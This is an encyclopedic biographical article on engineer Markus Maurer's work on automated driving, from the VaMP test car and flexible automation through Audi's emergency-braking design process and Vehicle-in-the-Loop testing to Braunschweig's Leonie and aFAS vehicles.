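# Markus Maurer: engineer of automated road vehicles in Munich, at Audi and in Braunschweig

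## The doctorate in Munich: a car that sees and chooses how much to drive itself

Markus Maurer is a German electrical engineer who has worked on automated driving since the early 1990s. He earned his diploma at the Technische Universität München in 1993, then joined the group of Ernst Dickmanns, a pioneer of computer vision for vehicles, at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, the armed forces' university in Neubiberg near Munich. He received his doctorate for this work in 2000, after he had moved to Audi, where he developed driver assistance systems from 1999 to 2007. Since 2007 he has been a professor at TU Braunschweig, where he heads the working group on electronic vehicle systems, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Markus Maurer*.

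A driver assistance system supports a human driver, who stays responsible for driving. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), for example, holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In automated driving, a technical system steers, accelerates and brakes based on its own perception of the road. Engineers who test this in ordinary traffic put a trained safety driver at the wheel, who watches the traffic, can take over at any moment, and remains in charge however long the car drives itself.

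### Vision as prediction and correction

In his dissertation, *Flexible Automatisierung von Straßenfahrzeugen mit Rechnersehen* (Flexible Automation of Road Vehicles with Computer Vision), Maurer (2000) developed a general concept from years of practice with the institute's test vehicles. Those vehicles all used the same vision method, the 4D approach, which Dickmanns' group also used to balance a rod on a cart, dock a hovercraft and guide aircraft on landing approaches.

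A video camera delivers far more data than the computers of the 1980s could search in real time. Dickmanns' method therefore keeps a model of the road and the other vehicles in the computer, in three dimensions of space and one of time, and uses each new image only to correct the model.

The loop starts when a program searches the image for groups of edges that could belong to a lane or the back of a car, and forms a hypothesis about an object. The program uses a model of motion to predict where the object will be when the next image is taken. From the camera's geometry, it then calculates where the object's edges should appear in that image, and searches mainly there. It uses the difference between the expected and measured positions to correct the model before starting the next round.

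In the notation of control engineering, the state x (distances, speeds, angles) advances from image k to image k+1 by

x(k+1) = Φ · x(k) + H · u(k)

Here Φ describes how things move if nobody intervenes, and H · u(k) is the effect of steering, accelerator and brake. The camera does not measure x itself, only features that depend on it, y(k) = C · x(k). If x* is the prediction, the corrected state is

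x = x* + K · (y − C · x*)

The gain K sets how far a single measurement may shift the model. A Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, computes K from the expected noise in the measurement and in the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a car 50 m ahead and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. For the next image, 0.1 s later, the predicted distance is 49 m. If the car appears 2000/d pixels wide at a distance of d metres, its predicted width is 40.8 pixels, and the computer searches for the two side edges about that far apart. It finds them 41.7 pixels apart, which fits a distance of about 48 m, so the prediction was 1 m too long. If the gain corrects the distance by half of the error, the new estimate is 48.5 m. If it also adds 1 m/s of closing speed for each metre of error, the closing speed becomes 11 m/s. The next prediction is then 47.4 m, or 42.2 pixels. The computer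 estimates the closing speed from the errors of its own predictions, without a sensor that measures it.

Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh granted that the method followed well-built roads, but thought it would be hard to extend to symbolic reasoning. His example was a program that would notice a young man in the next car with his arms around his girlfriend and give him plenty of room. Maurer disagreed. In the 4D approach, every object in the computer has a physical counterpart that the camera keeps checking, so a symbol such as "relevant vehicle ahead" can attach to something real. This is a good answer to the question of where symbols get their meaning, but a weaker one to Thorpe's example, because nothing in the Munich system represented what another driver was paying attention to.

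Maurer also warned that a vision system interprets rather than measures. The camera delivers a series of transitions from light to dark, and the system needs a good deal of background knowledge to identify them as the edge of a lane. The result remains a hypothesis, however well it has worked so far. Engineers can seldom calculate how reliable it is, so they have to find out on long test drives.

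### VaMP

The institute's older test vehicle, VaMoRs, was a Mercedes van, and critics of the field often objected that computer vision needed a truck to carry its equipment. Maurer's first large task was to build a passenger car that disproved this, VaMoRs-P, or VaMP for short. The institute planned it with Daimler-Benz, whose research workshop in Stuttgart did part of the conversion. T. Hildebrandt and K.-H. Siedersberger helped Maurer build it.

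According to *H.2.4 Sedan car VaMP 1993*, VaMP was a standard 1992 Mercedes 500 SEL fitted with an electric motor on the steering column, a modified brake booster, a second generator and two movable camera platforms. The safety driver sat at the front left and was always in charge. A computer operator sat behind, and the front right seat was free for a guest. In 1994 Maurer, Dickmanns and five colleagues presented the car in the conference paper "The seeing passenger car VaMoRs-P".

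Maurer thanks R. Behringer, D. Dickmanns, S. Fürst, R. Gregor, U. Hofmann, V. von Holt, M. Lützeler, A. Rieder, F. Thomanek and S. Werner for providing the perception modules. Behringer's program recognised the road and the car's position in its lane, and Thomanek's recognised other vehicles. Gregor worked on landmarks, and Werner on estimating the car's own motion from inertial sensors. Maurer worked on the stages after perception, which were controlling the vehicle and, later, deciding what it should do.

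VaMP's first big public appearance was the closing demonstration of Prometheus, a European research programme on road traffic that ran from 1987 to 1995. In 1994 VaMP and its Daimler-Benz twin, VITA II, drove in normal traffic on a three-lane motorway near Paris. InsideEVs reports speeds of 130 km/h, with safety drivers on board, and lane changes that the cars made "autonomously". According to Maurer, however, the human driver initiated the lane changes, and the decision software of the time only recommended them. He adds that the computers could handle only edges and very simple shapes, that they did not recognise other vehicles reliably enough, and that the human driver had to judge whether the system was still fit to drive.

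### From Munich to Odense

In November 1995 the group drove VaMP to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, and back. The route north went through Nuremberg, Würzburg, Hanover, Hamburg and Schleswig, almost all on motorways. The team wanted statistics on how well the system performed now that new processors had raised the computing power per chip about tenfold.

*A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports that the car steered and controlled its speed automatically for more than 1,600 km. It usually drove at between 80 and 130 km/h and reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of the Lüneburg Heath. It covered more than 100 km without interruption five times, and the longest such stretch was about 160 km. While following a lane, it very rarely strayed more than 0.2 m from the centre. It also made more than 400 lane changes, each triggered by the safety driver because no camera covered the traffic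 behind.

Lategahn, Schreiber and colleagues give the automated share as about 95 per cent, but the share of the whole trip was lower. Autonomous Vehicle International gives the length of the journey as 1,758 km (and names Copenhagen as the destination, where the accounts from the Munich group have Odense). Ninety-five per cent of that is 1,670 km, which agrees with "more than 1,600". But the road from Munich to Odense and back is over 2,000 km long, so 1,758 km is probably only the distance with the system switched on. Maurer does count this way. He leaves out towns and country roads that the system was not designed for, stretches where the team was trying out new perception software, and moments when the cameras had too much or too little light. He also leaves out the leg from Billund to Odense, because the law required both a safety driver and an operator on board.

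Besides the long automated stretches, there were many short ones. Road recognition failed repeatedly at construction sites, which its model of the road did not include. The program for detecting other vehicles missed some of them in fog or when the difference in speed was large. The controller could not yet change lanes at high speed, so the driver did it by hand. Maurer goes through the logbook for the section from Soltau to Hamburg, where the automated share was below average. The lane estimate failed at two construction sites and at the entrance to the Elbe tunnel. The driver also took over once to let a tailgater pass and once to brake for a slow vehicle. According to the page on the drive, the safety driver was responsible for spotting obstacles far ahead during the fastest stretch.

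Earlier that year a team from Carnegie Mellon had crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98 per cent of more than 5,000 km, while a human worked the accelerator and the brake. Maurer notes that the Americans adapted their driving to get a high percentage, while his own group was also trying to arrive on time. He does not conclude that his group did better, since light, road and traffic differed too much between the two drives. The Munich drive was the only one he knew of in which both steering and speed were automatic.

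The group returned with a list of six improvements. Five concerned vision: a wider view nearby, stereo vision, a stronger telephoto lens, better tracking of features, and colour, which matters at German construction sites because yellow lines there override the white ones. The sixth, introduced with the words "above all", was that the next system should be able to assess its own quality and detect its own errors at every level, from single edges to the choice of behaviour.

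### Flexible automation

This last item is close to the subject of Maurer's dissertation, which begins with the horse-drawn carriage. In some respects the carriage is still ahead of the car. A horse does not run into the carriage in front, keeps to the road when the coachman has fallen asleep, and finds the stable by itself when it is near home. A car needs its driver's attention all the time. In the 1990s, computer vision could take over some of what the horse did, but only on certain roads and in certain conditions. A designer who decided in advance what the car would always do had to either promise too much or leave most of its abilities unused.

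Maurer's solution was flexible automation, in which the degree of automation can change during the drive. This degree, meaning which driving functions the machine performs at a given moment, depends on what the user wants, the kind of road, and how well the system is working. The software stores the degree it can currently offer and the degree the user has selected, and activates only the functions included in both. The governing rule is that the machine may take over only those functions it can safely handle with its current performance.

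Maurer's standard for safe driving was an attentive human driver. He set a higher standard for perception, where he thought a machine that matched the best two per cent of drivers would be a valuable support for all the rest. He also compared the time the controller needed to build up brake pressure with the time the fastest two per cent of drivers needed. Reaction times can be compared in this way, but there was no such number for the understanding of a traffic situation. He expected fully automatic motorway driving to remain a research topic until machines could understand traffic situations as well as an attentive person.

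He also disagreed with earlier researchers about why automatic driving decisions went wrong. They wrote programs that assumed the car perceived everything relevant accurately and consistently, and they blamed perception when the car behaved badly. Maurer suspected the design of the decision software. Practised human drivers allow for their own limits and those of their car. On this view, better cameras would make failures rarer but would not correct a program designed for perfect perception.

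The resulting architecture has four layers and extends Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and fast control loops, and is the only part that engineers must adapt to each vehicle. The 4D layer above it estimates positions and speeds. The rule-based layer selects behaviours such as "approach" or "keep distance", and the knowledge-based layer holds the plan for the trip. On a test drive near Munich, the desired speed in the top layer stayed the same for a minute, a behaviour lasted several seconds, the estimated distance changed with every video image, and the brake pressure changed even faster.

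A central decision unit coordinates all this because specialised modules can interfere with each other. The module that directs the cameras may need the car to go slowly so that there is time to look at something by the roadside. The module that chooses the driving behaviour may need the cameras fixed on a dangerous vehicle, even if the car then misses a landmark on its route. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that mobile robots need no central control, but Maurer rejected this for safety-critical applications. In his system, the central unit starts the perception programs that a chosen degree of automation requires, waits for a report on their condition, and only then gives the software access to steering and brakes.

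The report on their condition comes from quality measures. Every controller carries its own, and a monitoring module compares them with the specification while the car is moving. For steering Maurer used, among others, the mean square of the lateral offset y from the lane centre over the last N control cycles, about one second:

J(k) = (1/N) · [y(k)² + y(k−1)² + … + y(k−N+1)²]

Because of the square, an offset of 0.4 m weighs sixteen times as much as one of 0.1 m. The measure is robust against random noise, but it rises only after the car has strayed. Maurer therefore added the time to line crossing. The computer assumes that the present steering rate continues, simulates the car's path, and works out when the car would touch the lane marking. This can reveal a dangerous steering command before it has any effect. He argues that as long as a human is responsible, this time must always be long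 enough for the driver to step in. The system would also hand the steering back at once if too much time passed between the exposure of an image and the steering controller's use of it.

A lane estimate that is wrong but steady can produce excellent marks in this scheme, because the lateral offset comes from the same lane recognition whose failures are the main worry. Modules for judging visibility and road surface condition existed only as preliminary work and were not yet part of the system.

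### What the cars demonstrated

The dissertation's abstract lists four degrees of automation that the group demonstrated: "hybrid adaptive cruise control", "automatic lateral guidance", "automatic emergency braking" and "autonomous longitudinal and lateral guidance". The group demonstrated the first two on public motorways and the other two only on the university's test ground.

The hybrid cruise control used cameras together with radar. In the minute of motorway driving that Maurer analyses, VaMP closed in on a car, settled behind it, sped up when that car changed lanes, and then braked for another. The software briefly dropped its hypothesis about the car in front, which made the selected behaviour flicker but did not affect the drive. During the second approach, VaMP came somewhat closer than intended because the team had capped the brake pressure so that a phantom obstacle could not cause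 full braking in traffic.

They raised the cap for the emergency braking tests. In the first run, the computer received a simulated stationary obstacle, and the car braked as hard as necessary. The second run used real perception, and the vehicle in front had to be moving slowly because the radar did not report stationary vehicles. VaMP detected it and immediately braked hard. The test shows that the chain from sensor to brake worked, but it did not cover a broken-down car standing in the lane, an obvious case for such a system.

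The old van, VaMoRs, made the fully automatic trip using the same program with different vehicle data. It waited, set off by itself, followed a road and stopped at a given point. Satellite positioning and a digital map were too imprecise for the stop, so the software included the stopping manoeuvre among its options only after the cameras had found a known landmark, which cut the uncertainty about a hundredfold. The setting was very simple, but this experiment shows the governing rule more plainly than any of the others, because the van held back an action until its position was certain enough.

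Maurer did not test the handover to ordinary people. All the drives in the dissertation had a specialist at the wheel or took place on closed ground. He calls the change from automatic to manual driving "not uncritical" and asks for an interface that warns the driver early and clearly and does not endanger untrained drivers. The concept relies on a driver who is ready whenever the car reduces its share of the driving, and it was still an open question whether a customer would be.

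He expected industry to shape the next stage more than universities would. ACC, the first product of its kind, was already on sale. He thought that whether cars would ever drive "autonomously" on public roads depended more on political will than on technical feasibility.

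## Driver assistance at Audi and the design method that came from it

Maurer worked at Audi in Ingolstadt from 1999 to 2007, first as a project manager and then as head of driver assistance development. Apart from technical papers, little about these years is public. Non-disclosure agreements are one reason, according to his chapter "A Personal Perspective" in Maurer and Winner's *Automotive Systems Engineering* (2013). They kept him from discussing any carmaker's functional architecture, so he used the one from his dissertation as his example.

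TU Braunschweig's publication list includes papers by Maurer on two production systems, ACC with collision warning in the Audi Q7 (2006, with W. Mielich and A. Breu) and ACC in the new Audi A4 (2007, with W. Geissler). In 2008 he and three co-authors described Vehicle-in-the-Loop, a way of testing a real car in simulated traffic. A second TU Braunschweig list includes conference papers on a traffic-jam assistant for partly automated driving at low speed (2002 and 2004) and on how drivers behave with assistance systems. K.-H. Siedersberger, who had helped him build VaMP, co-wrote several of these papers.

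Production cars adopted little of the self-monitoring that Maurer had called for in Munich. His example is an ACC radar that goes blind in rain or behind a dirty cover. The system must detect this and switch off. In the usual design, its control unit changes from the state "ACC active" to the state "sensor blind", and the information stays in that unit. Every further fault adds states and transitions, until engineers can hardly follow them and the driver cannot tell why a function is unavailable. Maurer wanted cars to keep this information centrally, as his Munich system had done, but in 2013 he still described this as future work.

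### When a car may brake by itself

Maurer's design method came from a research project at Audi on automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle can cause a crash, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Even when the obstacle is real, the driver may be about to steer around it. In Munich the team had limited the harm from such false detections by capping the brake pressure in traffic, but an emergency brake has to brake fully.

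Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its tyres can deliver 8 m/s², either for braking or for a swerve of 2 m to the side. Leaving out reaction time and the time needed to build up brake pressure, the car needs this distance to stop:

v² / (2a) = 400 / 16 = 25 m

The swerve takes √(2 · 2 / 8) ≈ 0.71 s, during which the car travels about 14 m. Between 25 m and 14 m, therefore, braking can no longer prevent the crash but steering still can. The car covers this stretch in little more than half a second. A system that brakes there may spoil the manoeuvre of a driver who had the situation in hand, since the tyres cannot deliver full braking and full steering at once. If it waits until 14 m, it takes no way out from the driver, but the car still hits the obstacle at

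√(400 − 2 · 8 · 14.1) ≈ 13 m/s

This is about 47 km/h, and the car has lost more than half of its kinetic energy. Braking from 20 m would have reduced the impact speed to 9 m/s. Braking later lowers the risk of a wrong intervention but also makes a justified one less useful.

Waiting does more harm at higher speeds, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. With these numbers, the two distances are equal at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). Below that speed, the driver runs out of room to swerve before running out of room to brake, so a system that waits until the last moment can still just stop the car. At 30 m/s, the car would start braking 21 m before the obstacle and hit it at almost 24 m/s.

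In the Audi project, the brake was to act only when the driver could no longer avoid the accident within the limits of the car's handling. Maurer credits this criterion to Stephan Kopischke's dissertation of 2000. The system was therefore meant to make collisions less severe, not to prevent them. Carmakers elsewhere also had to decide when the brake should act. At Volvo and Linköping University, Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson based this decision on a calculated probability of collision (*Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2002).

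Waiting also made it easier to argue that the system was acceptable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that human ability can serve as the measure of acceptable risk if the driver can overrule an assistance system, or if the system engages only where a human could no longer control the situation. Better sensors have since made earlier braking more attractive, but deciding when to intervene is still a problem. Maurer returned to it in a 2015 handbook chapter with Andreas Reschka and Jens Rieken. According to Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (Special Requirements of Automated Driving for Design), that chapter covers both the progress in perception and the uncertainty that remains in this decision.

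### Vehicle-in-the-Loop

The emergency brake was hard to test because it triggered late. If an intervention is justified only when a crash follows, every test of a justified intervention ends in a crash. Engineers could run test cars into foam cubes or use a driving simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce the deceleration of full braking together with a natural view of the road, and it may make the driver motion sick.

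Bock, Maurer and Färber (2007) describe a third way in *Vehicle in the Loop (VIL)*. The driver sits in a real car on Audi's otherwise empty test ground and wears a transparent display in front of the eyes. The display adds other vehicles to the driver's view of the real road, buildings and horizon.

Inertial sensors and corrected satellite positioning locate the car to about a centimetre, and a laser scanner tracks the driver's head. A computer in the boot uses both to place the simulated vehicles on a stored map of the test ground and draw them from the driver's point of view. Since the radar cannot detect a virtual car, a second computer calculates the data the radar would have produced, including its typical errors, which the team had measured for cars, lorries and motorcycles. The assistance system receives these data and operates the real brakes. The car slows down, and its new position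 goes back to the simulation.

This makes it safe to test full braking just before a collision, sudden braking by a car ahead, and a car cutting in. Engineers can also safely study cases in which the system should have braked but did not. The tests are repeatable because the simulated car starts its manoeuvre at a fixed point on the track or at a fixed position relative to the test car. An engineer can therefore change one line of the software and run the same near-accident again.

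Bock and colleagues compared drives behind real and simulated vehicles to find out whether people take the virtual cars seriously. When drivers approached a standing car at 80 km/h and had to brake hard, they started braking at the same point whether the car was real or virtual. When a virtual car ahead braked suddenly, they reacted after 0.95 s, close to published values for real traffic. In other manoeuvres, drivers reacted later to virtual cars than to real ones, by 0.84 s when a car cut in and by 3.8 s when the car ahead changed lanes. Bock and colleagues suspected that these delays were due to low sun, a bumpy road that made the virtual cars jump, and indicators that were too small and too dim.

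The delays matter for an emergency brake. At 20 m/s, a car travels 17 m in 0.84 s, which is more than the distance between the last chance to brake and the last chance to steer in the example above. The method was therefore well suited to testing how the car and its driver respond to hard braking, but less suited to measuring whether a driver would have swerved in time. The positive results also rest on a statistical assumption. Bock and colleagues wanted to show that behaviour was the same, and assumed that a significance level of 20 per cent would keep the risk of missing a real difference under 5 per cent. That risk also depends on the number of drivers and how much their behaviour varies, so the assumption needed a separate calculation.

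The method remained in use after the project ended. The University of the Bundeswehr München drives its *vehicle in the loop*, an Audi A6 with a virtual reality headset, on its own test track.

### A design process with two loops

Maurer and K.-F. Wörsdörfer first presented the design process from the emergency-braking project in 2002. Maurer published it again in a 2010 handbook chapter and in the 2013 volume. The process was a response to the V-model, the standard scheme for developing complex systems in the car industry. In the V-model, engineers break the requirements for the whole system down into requirements for its parts, build the parts, and then test from the parts up to the whole. Maurer valued the order this brought, but the V-model works best when the requirements are known at the start, and for a new assistance system they seldom are.

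His process is a circle with a short cut back to the beginning:

1. The engineers start from a need of the driver. Maurer notes that the need a driver feels can matter more for sales than the measurable effect of the system.
2. They define a function that could meet this need.
3. Experts from several departments examine the function on paper. They ask whether existing technology can deliver it, and whether untrained users can control its gaps and failures in every situation. They also check that users can understand its limits, that customers can afford it and that it suits the brand.
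4. If the experts find a conflict they cannot resolve, they return to the start and change the function. This short loop is cheap because nobody builds a prototype, although simulation and Vehicle-in-the-Loop can help.
5. If they agree on a function, the team builds a prototype and tests it. What they learn leads into the next round.

Maurer goes through a complete loop in *Forward Collision Warning and Avoidance* (2012). In a loop for the emergency brake, the engineers might first propose a brake that acts as soon as a crash is likely, because drivers want to avoid rear-end crashes. The experts object that the sensors are not reliable enough to rule out full braking at the wrong moment, which an untrained driver could not cope with. Before spending money on a car, the engineers then give up part of the benefit and narrow the function to braking when a crash is unavoidable.

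The short loop depends heavily on the experts' judgement, as Maurer's account of how Audi chose the forward-looking sensors for the A8 of model year 2010 shows. The developers examined several kinds of radar, laser scanners, single and stereo cameras and a camera that measures distance, most of them from more than one supplier. They had no established metrics or reference sensors for comparing them, so they relied on internal criteria and experience. Even a good decision could fail later, because sensors close to the production version arrived only shortly before the market launch. If those sensors fell short of the specification, the team had to repeat the loop and reduce the function.

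Maurer applied the same thinking to how a car company is organised. The first assistance teams formed around the parts they controlled, so brake engineers developed braking functions and headlight engineers developed lighting functions. When their sensors began to cover the same stretch of road, companies set up joint teams for perception. Maurer thought this put the boundary in the wrong place. A function can control the brakes through a simple interface, whereas the exchange between perception and function is complicated and will keep changing for decades. He therefore wanted perception and functions in one team, separate from the departments for brakes, steering and lights.

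His co-editor Hermann Winner was less convinced that the industry lacked methods. In his own chapter of their book, he writes that he knows of no gap that would require a new procedural method. He thinks the trouble is that engineers see the existing methods as paperwork and managers reward "heroic fire-fighting" more than preventing problems. The two positions are partly compatible, since Maurer's short loop needs managers who will let a team drop an attractive function early.

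### What changes without a driver

The third step of the process includes the question of whether untrained users can control the failures, which presupposes a driver. An ACC with a blind radar may switch itself off because a driver is there to take over, but in a car without a driver, switching off is itself a hazard. Graubohm and Maurer therefore argue that this reliance on a human fallback severely limits the use of established design methods for automated driving.

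The emergency brake in the example waited from 25 m to 14 m because the driver might still steer. A driverless car has no driver to wait for, so it must itself choose between braking and swerving. It could still brake for a phantom obstacle, but it can no longer avoid that danger by following the old rule of intervening only when a human is helpless.

Maurer's group published a revised process in 2017 in *Systematic Design of Automated Driving Functions Considering Functional Safety Aspects*, by Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues. They kept the two loops and the customer's benefit as the starting point, but moved the safety concept from a late stage to an early one and aligned the process with ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Graubohm and Maurer developed the process further in their handbook chapter, which appeared in 2024, with a free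 online version following in August 2025.

In the revised process, engineers first describe the intended function, its surroundings and a provisional structure of the system. They then look for hazardous events, meaning hazards in a specific traffic situation, such as unintended full braking on a busy motorway. Under ISO 26262 they rate each event by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or other people involved can control it. The last rating again shows how much the older methods depend on the driver, since without one, only other people on the road may be able to prevent the harm.

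The engineers derive safety goals from the hazardous events, and from these goals a functional safety concept, which specifies what the system must do to stay safe without yet choosing the technology. If they cannot find a workable concept, they go back and restrict the function or the places where the car may use it. They consider whether the restricted function would still sell only after making these restrictions. They then choose sensors and computers and write a second, technical safety concept. They may have to go back again at this stage, for instance if no known sensor has the range that the functional concept requires. After building the system, they test separately whether it is safe and whether it delivers the benefit they set out to provide.

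The 2002 process started from the driver. Graubohm and Maurer also consider the interests of everyone else who encounters the vehicle, including people on footpaths and cycle paths. They want developers to disclose the remaining risks while the design is still under way.

There is little evidence for the revised process so far. Graubohm and Maurer call it a descriptive model, which records how development proceeds in practice rather than prescribing an ideal. The changes draw on aFAS, a project on a driverless protective vehicle for motorway roadworks, and they use the same project to illustrate the process. In 2017 Graubohm and colleagues left the evaluation of their changes to future case studies in industry.

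## The Braunschweig chair and its test vehicles on public roads

In Braunschweig, Maurer again had test vehicles of his own, and his group described in publications how the vehicles worked. He became full professor of automotive electronics systems there in 2007. The chair belongs to the Institute of Control Engineering, which has two working groups, according to TU Braunschweig. Maurer heads the one for electronic vehicle systems, and the university still listed him in that post in November 2025. Heading the institute is a separate post, which Walter Schumacher held in 2002, as a colleague recalls in *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2023* (Electronic Vehicle Systems 2023), a yearbook edited by Maurer and Loba (2023).

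*Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2011* (Maurer, 2011) reports that Schumacher was by then working more and more on subjects outside the car industry, such as robotics. Maurer's group concentrated on automated driving, driver assistance and electric cars. That year the German Research Foundation approved two test rigs for the group. One was for Vehicle-in-the-Loop, the method from Maurer's years at Audi. The other was for reference sensors, which record a traffic situation more accurately than the sensors under test. Audi's developers had no such reference when they chose the sensors for the A8.

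### From Caroline to Leonie

In 2007 the university in Braunschweig entered Caroline, a self-driving VW Passat estate, in the Urban Challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The cars drove through a simulated town on a closed site, with stunt drivers providing the traffic. Caroline was one of 11 finalists from 89 teams and came seventh, the best result for a team from outside the United States. Maurer only arrived in Braunschweig that year, so Caroline was the forerunner of his group's work rather than a part of it.

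The follow-up project, Stadtpilot (City Pilot), began in the summer of 2008. It aimed to drive a car automatically around Braunschweig's 11 km inner ring road in ordinary traffic. The university paid for it entirely from its institutes' funds. Maurer's institute worked with the Institute of Flight Guidance and the University of Hildesheim, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) joined in 2010 to simulate the driving functions. Jörn Marten Wille led the project until January 2011. The car, Leonie, was another Passat estate, which Volkswagen had modified so a computer could control it.

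The first obstacle was the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which requires that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". This driver must be a person and must be able to control the vehicle at all times. *Stadtpilot*, by Nothdurft, Hecker and colleagues, describes how the team satisfied this rule by keeping a safety driver at the wheel and working out a safety concept with TÜV Nord, an inspection company that handles special permits for experimental vehicles. The state of Lower Saxony approved the concept and granted an exemption shortly before the first public demonstration.

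### Keeping the car controllable

The safety concept had to ensure that the safety driver could correct a mistake in time. On a narrow city street, even a small jerk of the steering can endanger a cyclist. The team therefore limited how far, how fast and how forcefully the computer could turn the steering wheel.

The permitted angle depended on the speed. For a car with wheelbase L and its front wheels at an angle δ, the sideways acceleration is roughly

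a = v² · tan δ / L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wheelbase is 2.7 m and the steering wheel turns 16 times as far as the front wheels. Turning the steering wheel by 160° then turns the front wheels by 10°. At 10 km/h this produces a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². At 60 km/h the formula gives 18 m/s², far more than the tyres can deliver, and the car skids. To stay below 2 m/s² at 60 km/h, the computer may turn the steering wheel by only about 18°. Even then, a false command can move the car a metre sideways in the first second.

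The team recorded the steering angles that a human driver needed in city traffic and set the steering limits to include them. They then had the computer turn the wheel suddenly at various speeds on a test site and checked whether the driver could still control the car.

A second group of rules determined when the computer could drive. The safety driver had to turn a key switch and hold down a button on the steering wheel for three seconds. The software then checked that someone was sitting in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, that the doors were closed, and that nobody was pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. It also checked the car's voltage, its stability control and the regular signals from every component. A recorder had to be running. The estimated error of the satellite position and the car's distance from its planned course each had to be under 40 cm. If any condition failed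 during the drive, the automatic mode ended at once and the safety driver had full control.

Leonie used a cruder version of the flexible automation in Maurer's dissertation. It returned the whole task to the driver if a single check failed, rather than reducing its share of the driving step by step, and it did not give the early warning that Maurer had asked for in Munich. A specialist who was already watching the traffic could cope with this sudden handover.

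The position check had a weakness similar to one in VaMP's quality measures. The software could only compare the estimated error with the limit, so a wrong position could still pass. Nothdurft and colleagues report that the usual monitoring methods did not stop the receiver from calculating wrong positions. They wanted an error below 10 cm without sudden jumps, which their expensive receiver did not reliably deliver, so they were developing a program that used a laser scanner to find lane markings and compare them with a map.

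As part of the concept, the team also tested every new software version on the computer, checked it in the stationary car and ran it through a set of traffic situations on closed ground before taking it onto the road. They bundled each approved version with the exact versions of all programs it depended on, so that nobody could change a part unnoticed.

### The demonstration of 8 October 2010

On 8 October 2010 Leonie drove for the press on a 2.5 km stretch of the ring road. In four hours it covered more than 40 km at up to 60 km/h. It kept its lane, followed the traffic, reacted when other cars merged in front of it, and made a U-turn at an intersection. Nothdurft and colleagues report no errors and no dangerous situations. That is a good result for a demonstration, but 40 km is too short a distance to show much about safety. After n kilometres without an error, the true error rate could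 still be as high as about 3/n per kilometre at 95 per cent confidence, which for 40 km is one error every 13 km.

Leonie could not recognise traffic lights. The co-driver entered their state on a touchscreen, and the car then braked or set off by itself. (DLR's *World first* (2010) says that the safety driver entered it, by pressing a red or a green button.) VaMP had recognised its lane on the motorway from the road markings, but lane recognition did not yet work well enough in the city. Leonie therefore located itself by satellite and inertial sensors and followed a line stored in a digital map. A laser scanner under the front bumper detected other vehicles, and a simple program selected which vehicle or traffic light the car should respond to.

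TU Braunschweig wrote in its press release *First automatic driving in real city traffic world wide* that Leonie could also avoid obstacles. But Nothdurft and colleagues list collision detection and avoidance among the abilities the team still had to develop. The university probably meant that the car kept its distance from vehicles ahead.

The university also announced a "world's first". Two days later The New York Times reported that Google's seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles on public roads without human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional intervention. Nothdurft and colleagues later called Stadtpilot "one of the first" projects of its kind worldwide and the first in Germany. In his yearbook, Maurer claimed the world's first *press demonstration* of such a drive in city traffic. This claim is easier to defend, since Google had tested its cars without inviting reporters.

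Accounts of how far Leonie had driven by the end of that year also differ. Nothdurft and colleagues give several hundred kilometres, while Maurer's yearbook gives more than 1,000 km in city traffic. Both distances are tiny next to Google's, but the university team was working from its own budget and was not really trying to compete on mileage.

The team next planned a radio link to the traffic lights and automatic lane changes, which require a reliable view of fast traffic approaching from behind. Leonie was also part of KOLINE, a publicly funded project on traffic flow, in which the car was to receive the queue length in each lane and adjust its speed and lane accordingly. A second car, Henry, was to use sensors closer to those in production cars.

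The attention that followed made Maurer more cautious in public. In *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2012*, which Maurer and Lichte (2012) edited, he wrote that fully automated vehicles would not be on public roads before 2030. He worried that a "famous search engine operator" was raising hopes in the United States that were bound to be disappointed. Years later he said he had unexpectedly ended up as an "admonisher".

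He was right about many of the companies that promised early success, some of which had left the market by 2023, but his date was too late. In December 2023 he took several rides through San Francisco without a safety driver, in cars operated by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. He recommended the trip to any decision-maker who doubted that such vehicles had a future, but added that a few rides could not show whether the cars were as safe as society required.

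### Taking the driver out of the protective vehicle

Maurer's group had meanwhile been working on a protective vehicle designed specifically to drive without a human. When crews mow the verge or clean a motorway, one or more protective vehicles follow them and shield them from the traffic. The vehicles move at less than 10 km/h, often on the hard shoulder, while cars and lorries pass close by. A protective vehicle is meant to take the impact if another driver fails to notice the roadworks, so the person driving it has one of the most dangerous places in the convoy.

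In 2011 Sebastian Ohl of Maurer's group and the Biberach University of Applied Sciences studied how to remove this person. They proposed two systems. In the simpler one, a self-driving warning board follows the working vehicle at a fixed distance. In the other, several driverless vehicles drive in formation to protect the whole convoy, which takes up to three people out of danger. The study used Maurer's design process from Audi, but started from the need to operate without a driver.

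The later project aFAS turned the idea into a working vehicle and showed it in flowing traffic in 2018. The vehicle had four operating modes:

- In manual mode, a human drives it to the site like any other lorry.
- In safe halt, it stands still. The change from manual to driverless operation takes place here.
- In follow mode, it drives along the hard shoulder behind the working vehicle and keeps its distance.
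- In coupled mode, it stays close behind the working vehicle to get past entries and exits, where the hard shoulder is interrupted.

The chosen task made the safety problem much smaller than it is for a driverless car. At 10 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about a metre. A protective vehicle also still serves its purpose when it is stationary on the hard shoulder. The system can therefore respond to many faults by stopping, which a driverless car in the fast lane cannot safely do.

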